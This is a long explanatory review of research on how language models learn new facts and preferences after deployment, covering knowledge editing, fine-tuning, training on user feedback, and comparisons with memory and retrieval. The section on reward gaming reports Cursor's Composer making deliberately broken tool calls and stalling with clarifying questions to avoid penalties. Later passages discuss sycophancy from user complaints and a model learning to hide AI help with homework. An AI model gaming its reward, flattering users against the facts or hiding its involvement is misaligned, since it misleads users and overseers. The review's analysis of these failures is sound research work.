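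After 10,000 single edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 91.3% of the original prompts from CounterFact, a standard set of made-up changes to facts. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026), an earlier method from three of the same researchers, reached 78.5% on a similar test in which four older editing methods fell to zero. Forgetting, at least as these tests measure it, is no longer inevitable.

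But only 49.0% of the edits worked when Liu and colleagues reworded the prompt, so the model had often learned only to complete a particular sentence. On another benchmark, ZsRE, 84.5% worked. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) also found that several other methods preserved edits through 10,000 updates but generalised weakly. None of these scores measures whether a model could work out that a Zorvathine container won't hold liquid nitrogen.

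Editing can also do damage that the usual tests miss. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, the model's MMLU score fell to chance, though it still gave the new answer to every edited prompt.

Anand then tested Qwen2.5-7B after gentler LoRA training on the same facts, which had not changed its MMLU score. He asked it about unedited facts and supplied a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59% before the edits to 47% afterwards. This was a stress test, since real searches rarely return such an even mix of good and bad sources. The result still matters to a firm that keeps some facts in the weights and the rest in documents, because every fact it trains in could make the model worse at using the documents.

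### Do new facts cause invented answers?

Researchers have long suspected that teaching a model unfamiliar facts makes it more likely to invent others. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question many times, counted a fact as unfamiliar if it never gave the right answer, and then varied the share of unfamiliar facts in the training data. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts it learned.

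Learning unfamiliar facts could severely damage a model's existing knowledge. After training only on such facts until it had learned them all, a model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had consistently answered correctly before. If training stopped early, it answered 95.6% correctly. Gekhman and colleagues recommended stopping early or removing the unfamiliar facts. Neither helps an owner who wants the model to learn those facts, since early stopping worked by leaving most of them unlearned.

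Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a way to teach a model new facts with less harm to what it already knows. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar facts, and accuracy on other familiar facts fell by about 15 points. The drop shrank to about 2 points when they penalised the model for moving away from the output probabilities of a frozen copy, saved after a short period of training on familiar facts, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. EWC and LoRA, which restrict changes to the weights rather than the outputs, gave little protection.

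Kaplan and colleagues also taught the model that made-up places were in certain countries, using either plausible names such as "Bergadena" or random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with plausible names and by at most 4 with random codes. If the loss came from a habit of guessing or a lack of capacity, the codes should have done as much harm. They instead attribute it to overlap between the internal signals for new and old names, the same dot product that governed interference in the two-weight model. By that reasoning, teaching the model a new meal limit threatens what it has learned about other spending limits more than what it has learned about French history.

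A model can also invent an answer to a question it never could have answered. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, traced part of this problem to instruction training, in which a model imitates detailed answers containing facts it hasn't learned. They tested Qwen3-4B's base version on every factual claim in a set of example answers, removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently, and trained it on the rest. They then asked the model for short biographies of 500 people, and 56% of its claims were correct, compared with 36% after training on the unedited answers. But the model had become more cautious without becoming better informed. It refused to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4, and made about half as many correct claims in total.

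Training on thorough restatements of a text may also make a model invent fewer false claims. When Yang and colleagues asked models for longer summaries of the articles from memory, the model trained on the original text mostly added false claims. The EntiGraph model added more of the articles' main points, with only a small increase in false claims.

Becker and colleagues' filter would remove a new expense limit from the training data, and so would skipping high-energy tokens. Becker and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning a poor way to add facts anyway, and recommend retrieval or continued pretraining.

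## Can a model learn from its users' corrections while it is in use?

The training methods described so far need somebody to prepare examples, but an assistant in daily use receives corrections without that work. For example, an assistant tells an employee that she can claim 50 pounds for a client dinner, and she replies, "No, it's been 75 since October." A programmer keeps a suggested edit or deletes it. An agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and gets an error message. Each of these reactions is evidence about whether the model's output was right, but most systems discard it when the conversation ends.

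Software can turn a user's reaction into a gradient step by reducing it to a score or by showing its text to a copy of the model that acts as a teacher.

### Turning reactions into scores

Scoring is simple for an edit, which the user either keeps or deletes. For the employee's reply, a second language model can act as judge and give the answer before it a −1. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, but it needs a standard for what counts as high. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, gets one by having the model answer the same question several times. If answer $i$ has the score $r_i$ and there are $G$ answers, its advantage is

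$$A_i = r_i - \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_G}{G}$$

If one answer in five is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer has an advantage of +0.8 and each wrong one −0.2. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. When all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. (The original method also divides by the spread of the scores. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that makes an AI code editor, explains that it dropped this step because it magnifies trivial differences between equally correct answers.)

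Live conversations don't supply groups of answers. The employee asks once and reacts to the one answer she gets, so the firm can't see how she would have reacted to four others. The score is also imprecise, because a −1 counts against "You can claim up to" as much as against "50".

### Showing the correction to a teacher

In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the model learns from the text of the feedback. Their method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), is a close relative of SDFT, except that the teacher reads feedback on the student's answer instead of a demonstration. The student answers question $x$ with the tokens $y$, and feedback $f$ comes back. The teacher then rereads the answer with $f$ in its context window, and training minimises

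$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi$ is the teacher, which the gradient step leaves alone. Nobody has to write a corrected answer, and one attempt is enough.

In this method, each possible token has an advantage, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Suppose the student gave "50" a probability of 90%, and the teacher, with the employee's reply in its context, gives it 5%. The advantage of "50" is ln(0.05/0.9), or −2.9. If the student gave "75" a probability of 2% and the teacher gives it 90%, its advantage is +3.8. As with SDFT, the rest of the wording hardly changes.

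Cursor used a similar technique for failed tool calls when it trained its Composer 2.5 model, though on training tasks rather than in live sessions. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one "Tool not found" error among hundreds of valid calls barely affects the final score of a long task. The training software therefore inserted a reminder listing the available tools just before the mistake, and moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only.

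Hübotter and colleagues measured forgetting after training Qwen3-8B on programming problems, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. The last column averages scores for instruction following, difficult user requests, creative writing and general knowledge.

| Qwen3-8B | Programming | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
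| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

The model learned the most with SDPO and lost the least of its existing ability, though the differences in the last column are small and its creative writing score still fell from 13.7 to 11.1. This test also involved only one round of training. *Denser ≠ Better* trained models on four tasks in succession and found that SDPO caused more forgetting than ordinary reinforcement learning. SDPO also depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. Hübotter and colleagues got worse results from SDPO than from GRPO with a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model.

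Users' messages are less reliable feedback than error messages, but training on them can still improve a model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) used each user's next message as the feedback. The training data was 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, selected for signs of dissatisfaction or requests for changes. Training on these raised Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were about half as large and a score for mathematics and programming fell by 0.6 points. Changes of subject did little harm. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the teacher agreed with the student almost everywhere, so there was almost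 nothing to learn.

Owners can run a quick test of whether feedback is worth training on. In *Productionizing self-distillation methods*, Sallade and Scharfstein (2026) recommend giving the model the task with and without the feedback in its context window. If the feedback doesn't improve the answer, the model has nothing to learn from it. Sallade and Scharfstein work at Applied Compute, which sells this kind of training, and they give no scores. They also report that in some runs the target behaviour improved within ten steps, but the gains did not carry over because the model had memorised a narrow dataset or copied an unrelated habit of the teacher.

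### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains on the reactions of a very large number of users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

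$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size. Because the policy-gradient calculation is valid only for actions sampled from the current model, Cursor had to release each new version to users before it could collect data for the next step, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, users were accepting about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from withholding the ones they would have rejected.

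*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a longer cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights and runs the new version through its test suites, including one built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version. The process takes about five hours, which keeps the training data on-policy or close to it.

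In a trial of Composer 1.5, in which some users got the updated model and others didn't, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and only a company with Cursor's traffic could have detected them. If 10% of follow-ups were dissatisfied beforehand, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring the figure to 9.7%. Telling those two rates apart takes about 147,000 follow-ups for each version, by the usual rule of thumb for such trials. A firm of 40 people who each send 20 a day would need about a year to collect enough for both versions. Training faces the same noise, and Jackson and colleagues say their method needs large batches to make progress.

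Cursor doesn't name the base model of Composer 1.5. It built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. On the product page that now presents Composer 2.5, Cursor still describes releasing new versions several times a day, improved by real interactions. An open-weight base therefore doesn't prevent this kind of training. But Cursor pools what it learns from its users, so a programmer who corrects Composer contributes a tiny part of an update that goes to everyone, and her next session won't reflect her correction in particular. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for individual organisations.

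### When the model games its reward

Live training also produced two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor's software originally discarded any example in which its model, Composer, had called a tool incorrectly. Failed attempts at a task received a negative reward, but broken tool calls received none, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

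In the other case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question let it avoid making an edit that could be penalised. The habit was harder to recognise as a fault because asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward counteracted this habit, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

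Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate a model that cheats, whereas a simulated test records a higher score. That seems right for the broken tool calls but is less convincing for the questions, because users' reactions had been reinforcing the problem and a chart of edit rates revealed it. A small owner can draw the same chart, but with a few dozen sessions a day, it would take some time to distinguish a steep decline from an ordinary quiet week.

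### Training a private model on one person's conversations

OpenClaw-RL applies live training to a model that an individual hosts. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a personal computer and can use its files and programs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, connected it to a training system with four components that run at the same time, so that none has to wait for another:

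- The environment, which here is just the user's own computer, sends her messages and the results of tool calls to a server.
- The model server answers them with the current weights.
- The judge, another language model, scores past answers and extracts corrections.
- The trainer updates the weights and passes them to the model server at set points, so no answer starts with one version and ends with another.

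Suppose the user asks for help with a spreadsheet and then writes, "You should have checked the file first." The software pairs this message with the answer before it. The judge reads the pair several times, scoring it +1, −1 or 0 each time, and the majority becomes the final score. The judge also decides whether the message contains a usable correction, unlike a message such as "Thanks, looks good." Since this one does, the judge condenses it into a short hint for a teacher copy of the model, much as in SDPO. The trainer adds the loss from the score to the loss from the hint and takes a training step after every 16 samples.

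Hints can be vague or wrong, and a bad one makes the teacher's predictions very different from the student's. When there are several candidates, the software chooses the hint that gives the most overlap between the student's and the teacher's most likely tokens. It also caps the teacher's influence on any one token. Choosing hints at random raised the number of sessions needed with a 32-billion-weight model from about 12 to 16.

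The users in the personalisation experiment were simulated. Qwen3-32B played a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher who wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The tasks were school mathematics problems, and the agent used a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. The opening message of a session never mentioned the preference. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the model's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row:

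| Method | Three users sharing a model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The right-hand column shows the results relevant to a person who owns the model alone. In that column, training only tied with the memory tools, and for the student it was clearly slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helped because the three preferences are related. However, three users also supply data three times as fast, which may fully explain the benefit.

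Each preference would fit in one sentence. Someone who wrote "no bold text or numbered lists" in a memory file could expect the model to follow it in the next session. The memory tools probably needed 15 sessions because a small model took that long to infer the rule from complaints. Training still saves space in the context window, as Wang and colleagues point out.

### Why different feedback needs different updates

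Real messages often mix several kinds of feedback. The employee might write, "It's 75 now, not 50. Could you put it in a table? And when is the next train to Leeds?" Training on the whole message could teach the model both the new limit and a habit of answering every expenses question with a table.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into separate points and uses a method called SLIFT to sort them by how they relate to the original question. A point is a Fix if every fully valid answer must satisfy it, like the correct limit. A Spec is compatible with the question but optional, like the table. A Null gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, like the train. In the real conversations studied, Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null.

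The base model does all this sorting itself, and SLIFT then trains two LoRA adapters. The Generalist learns only from the Fixes. Its SDPO-style teacher is given no other part of the message, and training penalizes the Generalist for moving away from the base model's usual probabilities. The Specialist takes a question and the Generalist's answer, and outputs either KEEP or APPLY with a short instruction, such as to present two questions as bullet points. After an APPLY, the Generalist revises its answer once, so optional preferences affect only the answers where they seem to belong.

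Li and colleagues tested the method on MemoryBench, where another model plays the user and the test consists of new requests. They also trained on 15,000 real exchanges drawn from WildChat, and tested the results on instruction following and AlpacaEval:

| Qwen3-8B | MemoryBench, simulated feedback | Instruction following, real feedback | AlpacaEval, real feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2 | 82.6 | 44.5 |
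| SDPO on whole messages | 49.6 | 79.8 | 41.8 |
| Fixes only | 51.9 | 84.4 | 47.0 |
| Fixes and Specs in one adapter | 52.3 | 82.9 | 44.6 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 86.4 | 47.7 |

Putting Fixes and Specs into the same adapter removed almost all of the gain from real feedback. The Specialist also needed training examples in which KEEP was the right output. Without them, the score for instruction following fell to 72.2, ten points below the untrained model. General knowledge stayed level with SLIFT. On MemoryBench, two retrieval methods scored 0.2 and 0.3 points below the untrained model, and four memory systems scored between 1.7 and 6.2 points below it, though notes about old requests may have little relevance to new ones.

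Plain SDPO made the model worse in Li and colleagues' comparison, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues had found that it helped. The two groups selected different conversations from WildChat, and Li and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter with a learning rate taken from the earlier experiments, so their comparison may not reflect the best results SDPO can achieve. Still, an owner can't count on raw messages to improve a model.

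Simulated feedback was also much cleaner than real feedback. A separate model judged whether each user's first reaction was relevant to the answer, gave a reason to think something was wrong with it, and was specific enough to act on. All three were true of 97.0% of the simulated reactions in MemoryBench and 50.4% of the real ones. Matching the two sets for type of task barely narrowed the gap.

### How far does one person's feedback go?

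A person who sends 30 follow-ups a day, half of them usable, produces 15 training samples, or about one OpenClaw-RL step. That could be enough to teach a simple, consistent preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model with a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers. The judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. The trained model did at least as well as the original did when its prompt fully described the user's tastes. In another run, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones.

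Simulated users are a limited test because they apply the same rule every time. A real person might ask for short answers on Monday and complain on Tuesday that one left out the reason. When Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new one. That is useful if someone has changed her mind, but a method that adapts this quickly could also adapt to complaints that only reflect a bad week.

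Users often close the window without replying, either because the answer was good or because they have given up. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the curated WildChat set ended after a single answer, so they contain no reaction to train on. The replies that users do send will tend to come from people who wanted something different.

This makes flattery a risk, though none of these experiments measured it. Suppose an employee in Leeds, where the lower limit still applies, is correctly told that she can claim only 50 pounds and replies, "That can't be right, everyone gets 75." A judge may well still score the answer −1, and a teacher that has read her reply may raise the probability of "75". Coworkers who accepted the same answer sent no feedback to offset her complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that SDPO maximises the user's satisfaction,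 and agreement can satisfy users. They warn that follow-ups may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from deliberate manipulation.

The OpenClaw-RL experiment shows how literally a model may follow its user. The model learned to praise pupils because the simulated teacher looked for phrases of praise, and to hide that AI had helped with homework because the simulated student wanted that.

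Some signals depend less than a thank-you does on how pleasant the model was, such as whether an edit is still in the code a week later or whether a test passes. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets feedback. SLIFT also helps a little, because it classes praise with no requested change as Null. But it would probably class the Leeds complaint as a Fix, because a valid answer must give the right limit and the model doing the sorting is given only the question and the claim, with no expenses policy to check them against. A firm could let the assistant learn tone and layout from its users, and send any correction of a fact to the finance manager before it reaches the training data.

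## Do updated weights outperform memory files and retrieval?

A fair comparison would give one model the same new material as trained weights, as notes and as a searchable store, and set it the same test each time. Several of the experiments above came close to this for plain facts. A model that could read the right document did at least as well as one trained on it, though a model trained with SDFT did nearly as well. Facts are the easiest case for notes, but firms also want a model to learn skills, keep track of long projects and imitate a particular person's judgement, and the results vary more for those tasks.

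### Eight methods on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. Two improve text that the model reads (GEPA and ACE), four train all its weights (SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO), and two fall in between (Cartridges and in-place test-time training). The model went through a series of stages, and the researchers tested it on all of them after each one. The weight training was brief, with 500 examples per stage and about 16 gradient steps. None of the methods searches a document store, so the experiment compares weights with prompts and playbooks but not with retrieval.

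In the first setting, the model learned to call software tools, then answer questions about financial reports, then answer biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the optimiser moved on to biology. ACE followed a similar pattern with smaller swings. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above the untrained model's. Scores for Cartridges and test-time training mostly stayed flat or declined.

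GEPA's loss is easier to repair than ordinary forgetting because the weights never changed. The researchers carried a single prompt from stage to stage, and the optimiser rewrote it for biology. Anyone who had saved the finance prompt could reload it and recover the finance score, so a firm that knows which task it is running can keep one prompt for each. The answer format may also explain part of the drop. Each task required a different format, and answers in the wrong one scored zero, so a prompt that asked for biology's answer tags could fail every finance question even if the arithmetic was correct.

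The second setting used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. After each of three updates, the researchers tested 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones, and counted an answer as right if its word-overlap score, F1, was at least 0.5. GEPA did best on the changed facts. Its score on them rose from 0.18 after the first update to 0.24 after the third, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO best balanced learning changed facts with retaining unchanged ones, and did not improve on one at the expense of the other. It averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model, with a gain of 6.2 points at the second update.

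The fall in SDFT's score disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data. Many of the Wikipedia changes were only new formatting or reordered lists. One test item gives Buenos Aires as the new answer for São Paulo's twin city, although São Paulo has several. For the cleaned version, the researchers kept only relations with a single checkable answer, had a language model remove cosmetic edits, and gave partial credit. SDFT's score on unchanged facts then stayed level with the untrained model's, but it didn't learn the changed facts. GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, and its score on unchanged facts again held steady.

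Even GRPO's gain may not come from learning new facts. The researchers list the training and test facts separately, and if the two sets don't overlap, training the weights on one could not teach the model the other. GRPO may instead have made the model better at guessing or at giving short answers in the right form. GEPA may have had an unfair advantage, because its optimiser worked from scores on the validation facts.

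In the third setting, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Training went year by year from 2015 to 2020. The untrained model was right about half the time. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting later years. GEPA had filled its prompt with general advice about reading accounts, and GRPO had probably reinforced answers that were right by luck. SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62% on later years and stayed near 50% on past years. Cartridges kept both at roughly 55% to 58%.

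That 62% is weak evidence of learning. Towards the end of training, only one later year was left to predict. It had 50 reports, and random guessing would get 31 or more of them right about 6% of the time. It would also be odd for a model to learn something from past years that helped only with future ones.

The fourth setting comes closest to office work. In a simulated version of Gmail, an agent might have to create a label, rename it and apply it to a particular email, with each step depending on the one before. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's from zero to 40.0%. These results don't show which method is better, because the models differed in size and the small one trained on recordings of the larger one succeeding, while the playbook drew on the agent's own attempts and had no separate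 test tasks. They do suggest that fine-tuning can bring a small model fairly close to one four times its size on a narrow job. On ten-step chains, both models nearly always failed.

Two of the method names are also misleading. In standard SDFT, the teacher is given an example answer that the student can't see. Here the researchers instead used the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher, to keep the student close to its earlier behaviour. A teacher that hasn't seen a new fact can't pass it on, so SDFT's failure to learn the changed facts may apply only to this version. The researchers describe SDPO as "sequential DPO", which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the SDPO of Hübotter and colleagues, a teacher is instead given feedback on the student's answer, so these results aren't evidence about that method. Plain supervised fine-tuning also did poorly, but in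 the skills and share-price settings its learning rate was a tenth of SDFT's, because higher rates made the model collapse.

### Training on a long project

Compaction loses more detail each time the context fills up, so training should help most on long projects. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* that an assistant keep the day's conversations in its context window and train on them overnight. To test the idea, they had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens each about software projects. The conversations contained three kinds of information: the user's preferences, such as changing only the code she asked about; corrections, such as what to use in place of a Python function that doesn't exist; and facts about the project, such as a limit of 100 requests per minute.

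In their method, Claude first reads the conversations and lists what is worth remembering. It then writes 20 short exchanges about each item, like those the user might later have with the assistant. Finally, they train a rank-16 LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on the exchanges, about 18,000 per project.

For comparison, Dennis and colleagues compacted each conversation to a sixth of its length, added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project, and repeated this twice more. They then asked 1,146 questions about the original conversations:

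| What the model had | Preferences | Corrections | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| The context after three compactions | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| The adapter, with no context | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| The full original conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

The adapter beat compaction on all ten projects. The first compaction caused most of the loss, reducing accuracy from 90.1% to 43.2%. This is a serious concern for assistants whose only long-term memory is repeated summaries.

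But Dennis and colleagues didn't test the most obvious alternative, which is to skip training and give the model the list of short items that their method produces first. The list has about 920 items per project and covers the original conversation and all three continuations. At 40 tokens each, the items would total about 37,000 tokens, less than the original conversation, which the model could read with 90.1% accuracy. The software could have put the whole list in the context window or searched it for each question. That might well have beaten the adapter, at least on corrections and project facts.

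Each time a new conversation arrived, Dennis and colleagues trained a fresh adapter on everything so far instead of updating the previous one, and accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%. That is a good result for periodic retraining, but it doesn't show that a model can train on Monday's work, then on Tuesday's, and still remember Monday's. When O'Neill and colleagues added facts to the weights one after another, the model lost most of the earlier ones.

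Retraining on everything also takes longer as the project grows. One adapter covering four conversations took 8.2 hours to train on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. At about two hours per conversation, a developer who has one such conversation every working day would need about 20 hours to retrain by the end of the second week. She would have to drop old material, rent faster hardware or retrain less often.

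Dennis and colleagues did not measure general knowledge or general coding ability. They argue that the training deliberately directs the model's capacity towards the user, but a developer would still want to know whether her assistant had become worse at programming. The questions mostly test recall, so a model could score well by stating the limit of 100 requests per minute, even if it then wrote code that ignored it. Claude wrote the conversations and the training exchanges, extracted the test questions and graded the answers.

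One of their findings is useful to anyone who trains an adapter like this. The usual sign of overtraining, a rise in the average loss on held-out questions, appeared after three passes through the data, but the model kept getting more answers right until the eighth. The average rose because the model became very confident about a few tokens where the expected answer used different words. The median loss kept falling along with the number of wrong answers. (They chose eight passes by looking at the test questions themselves, which may flatter the final score a little.)

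### An agent that learns only through notes

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compared good notes against no learning, whereas Dennis and colleagues compared training against a poor form of notes. It used the banking tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent has to find the right rule among about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to a database. Software checks the database at the end, so a persuasive conversation doesn't improve the score.

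All the agents could search the policy documents. Some also had a memory, which started empty. After each conversation, the model wrote down one rule in the form "when this happens, do that", and it could search these rules in later conversations. In one version it learned only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, much as an employee might see how a colleague resolved a ticket. Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times. The table gives the average success rate per attempt:

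| What the agent could search | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents only | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Also its own rules, learned from success or failure | 10.3% | not tested |
| Also its own rules, learned from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Also the other model's finished rules | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often with corrections as with document search alone. It did even better with rules that the stronger Claude model had written. A firm could therefore have an expensive model write the rules and a cheaper one use them, which isn't possible with an adapter. Claude also gained from Mistral's rules, because the two models had solved different tasks.

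However, the agents met the same 97 tasks each time, with the customer's wording varied. The results therefore show that an agent can learn to handle situations that recur, as many customer requests do. They are less encouraging about new situations. First-round success was about the same with memory as without it, even though by the later tasks an agent's memory already held rules from most of the earlier ones.

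Storing the right rule also didn't guarantee success. In the fourth round, Mistral Large solved only 23 of the 97 tasks, although it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure. After solving a task once with the help of corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. Poor searches or badly written rules may explain some of these failures. But even when the benchmark puts the relevant documents directly into the models' instructions, the best models solve only about 40% of the tasks, so using the knowledge must be a large part of the difficulty.

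Training might help with that, since it can change how a model carries out a procedure as well as what it reads. Tablan and colleagues didn't test training. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system, and the feedback they used was always correct, unlike most feedback from customers. A useful follow-up would train an adapter on the same corrections, then give the agent with the adapter and the agent with the memory system new tasks governed by the same policies.

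### One adapter for each person

Researchers have compared training and retrieval most directly on personal data. The usual benchmark is LaMP, which tests whether a model can predict a particular person's choices, such as her tag for a film, her rating of a product or her title for a paper. Researchers either train an adapter on her earlier choices or have the model search them.

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced OPPU, which trains one adapter per person, in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. They first trained Llama-2-7B on each task with other people's data, then trained a separate adapter for each of the 100 users with the longest histories. When tagging films, the model was right 47.8% of the time without personal data, 60.0% with the adapter alone, 62.2% with the person's four most similar past choices retrieved into its context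 window, and 64.5% with both. Across all seven tasks, adding the adapter to retrieval improved results by about 2.5% on average.

The adapter was more useful when nothing in the person's history was close to the current request. Tan and colleagues repeated four of the tasks using only the 100 least similar items from each person's history. On paper titles, retrieval did no better than a model with no personal data, while the adapter still helped. On tweets, retrieval still did better than the adapter, perhaps because any tweet shows something about how its author writes.

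Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, got a much worse result for adapters. Averaged over seven LaMP tasks, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07% and the two together by 15.98%. Salemi and Zamani trained the adapters only on each user's own data and didn't restrict the test to people with long histories. Adapters helped more when there was more data per person, and helped most on a private email collection that the base model was unlikely to have seen in its original training.

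Salemi and Zamani's conditions are closer to those of someone who downloads a model and has only her own files. OPPU's conditions are closer to those of a company, which can train a model on the task with data from thousands of users before it trains an adapter for any one of them.

A later comparison covered more ways of putting a person's history into text. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on ten tasks with randomly chosen users. The writing score is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the person actually wrote:

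| Personal information | Classification accuracy | Writing score | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 0.287 | 32 ms |
| Two past items found by keyword search | 50.7% | 0.301 | 45 ms |
| A written profile of the person | 56.5% | 0.312 | 67 ms |
| The whole history in the context window | 57.5% | 0.310 | 462 ms |
| One trained adapter per person | 56.8% | 0.301 | 36 ms |
| An adapter generated from a profile and past items | 58.0% | 0.322 | 40 ms |

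The private adapter easily beat keyword search on classification but only matched it on writing. A written profile did about as well as the adapter on classification and better on writing. The model can write the profile itself, and the person can read and correct it. The profile is a better baseline than keyword search, which retrieved just two items from the history. The adapter was clearly better on speed, answering about 13 times as fast as the model did with the whole history in its context.

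The generated adapter had the best averages, but it relies on retrieval as well as weights. For every request, the software searches the person's history and combines what it finds with her profile, and a second network generates an adapter from the result. Tan and colleagues had to train that network on data from many users. For people unlike those in the training data, putting the whole history in the context window worked better than the adapter for sorting news (65.5% versus 62.4%).

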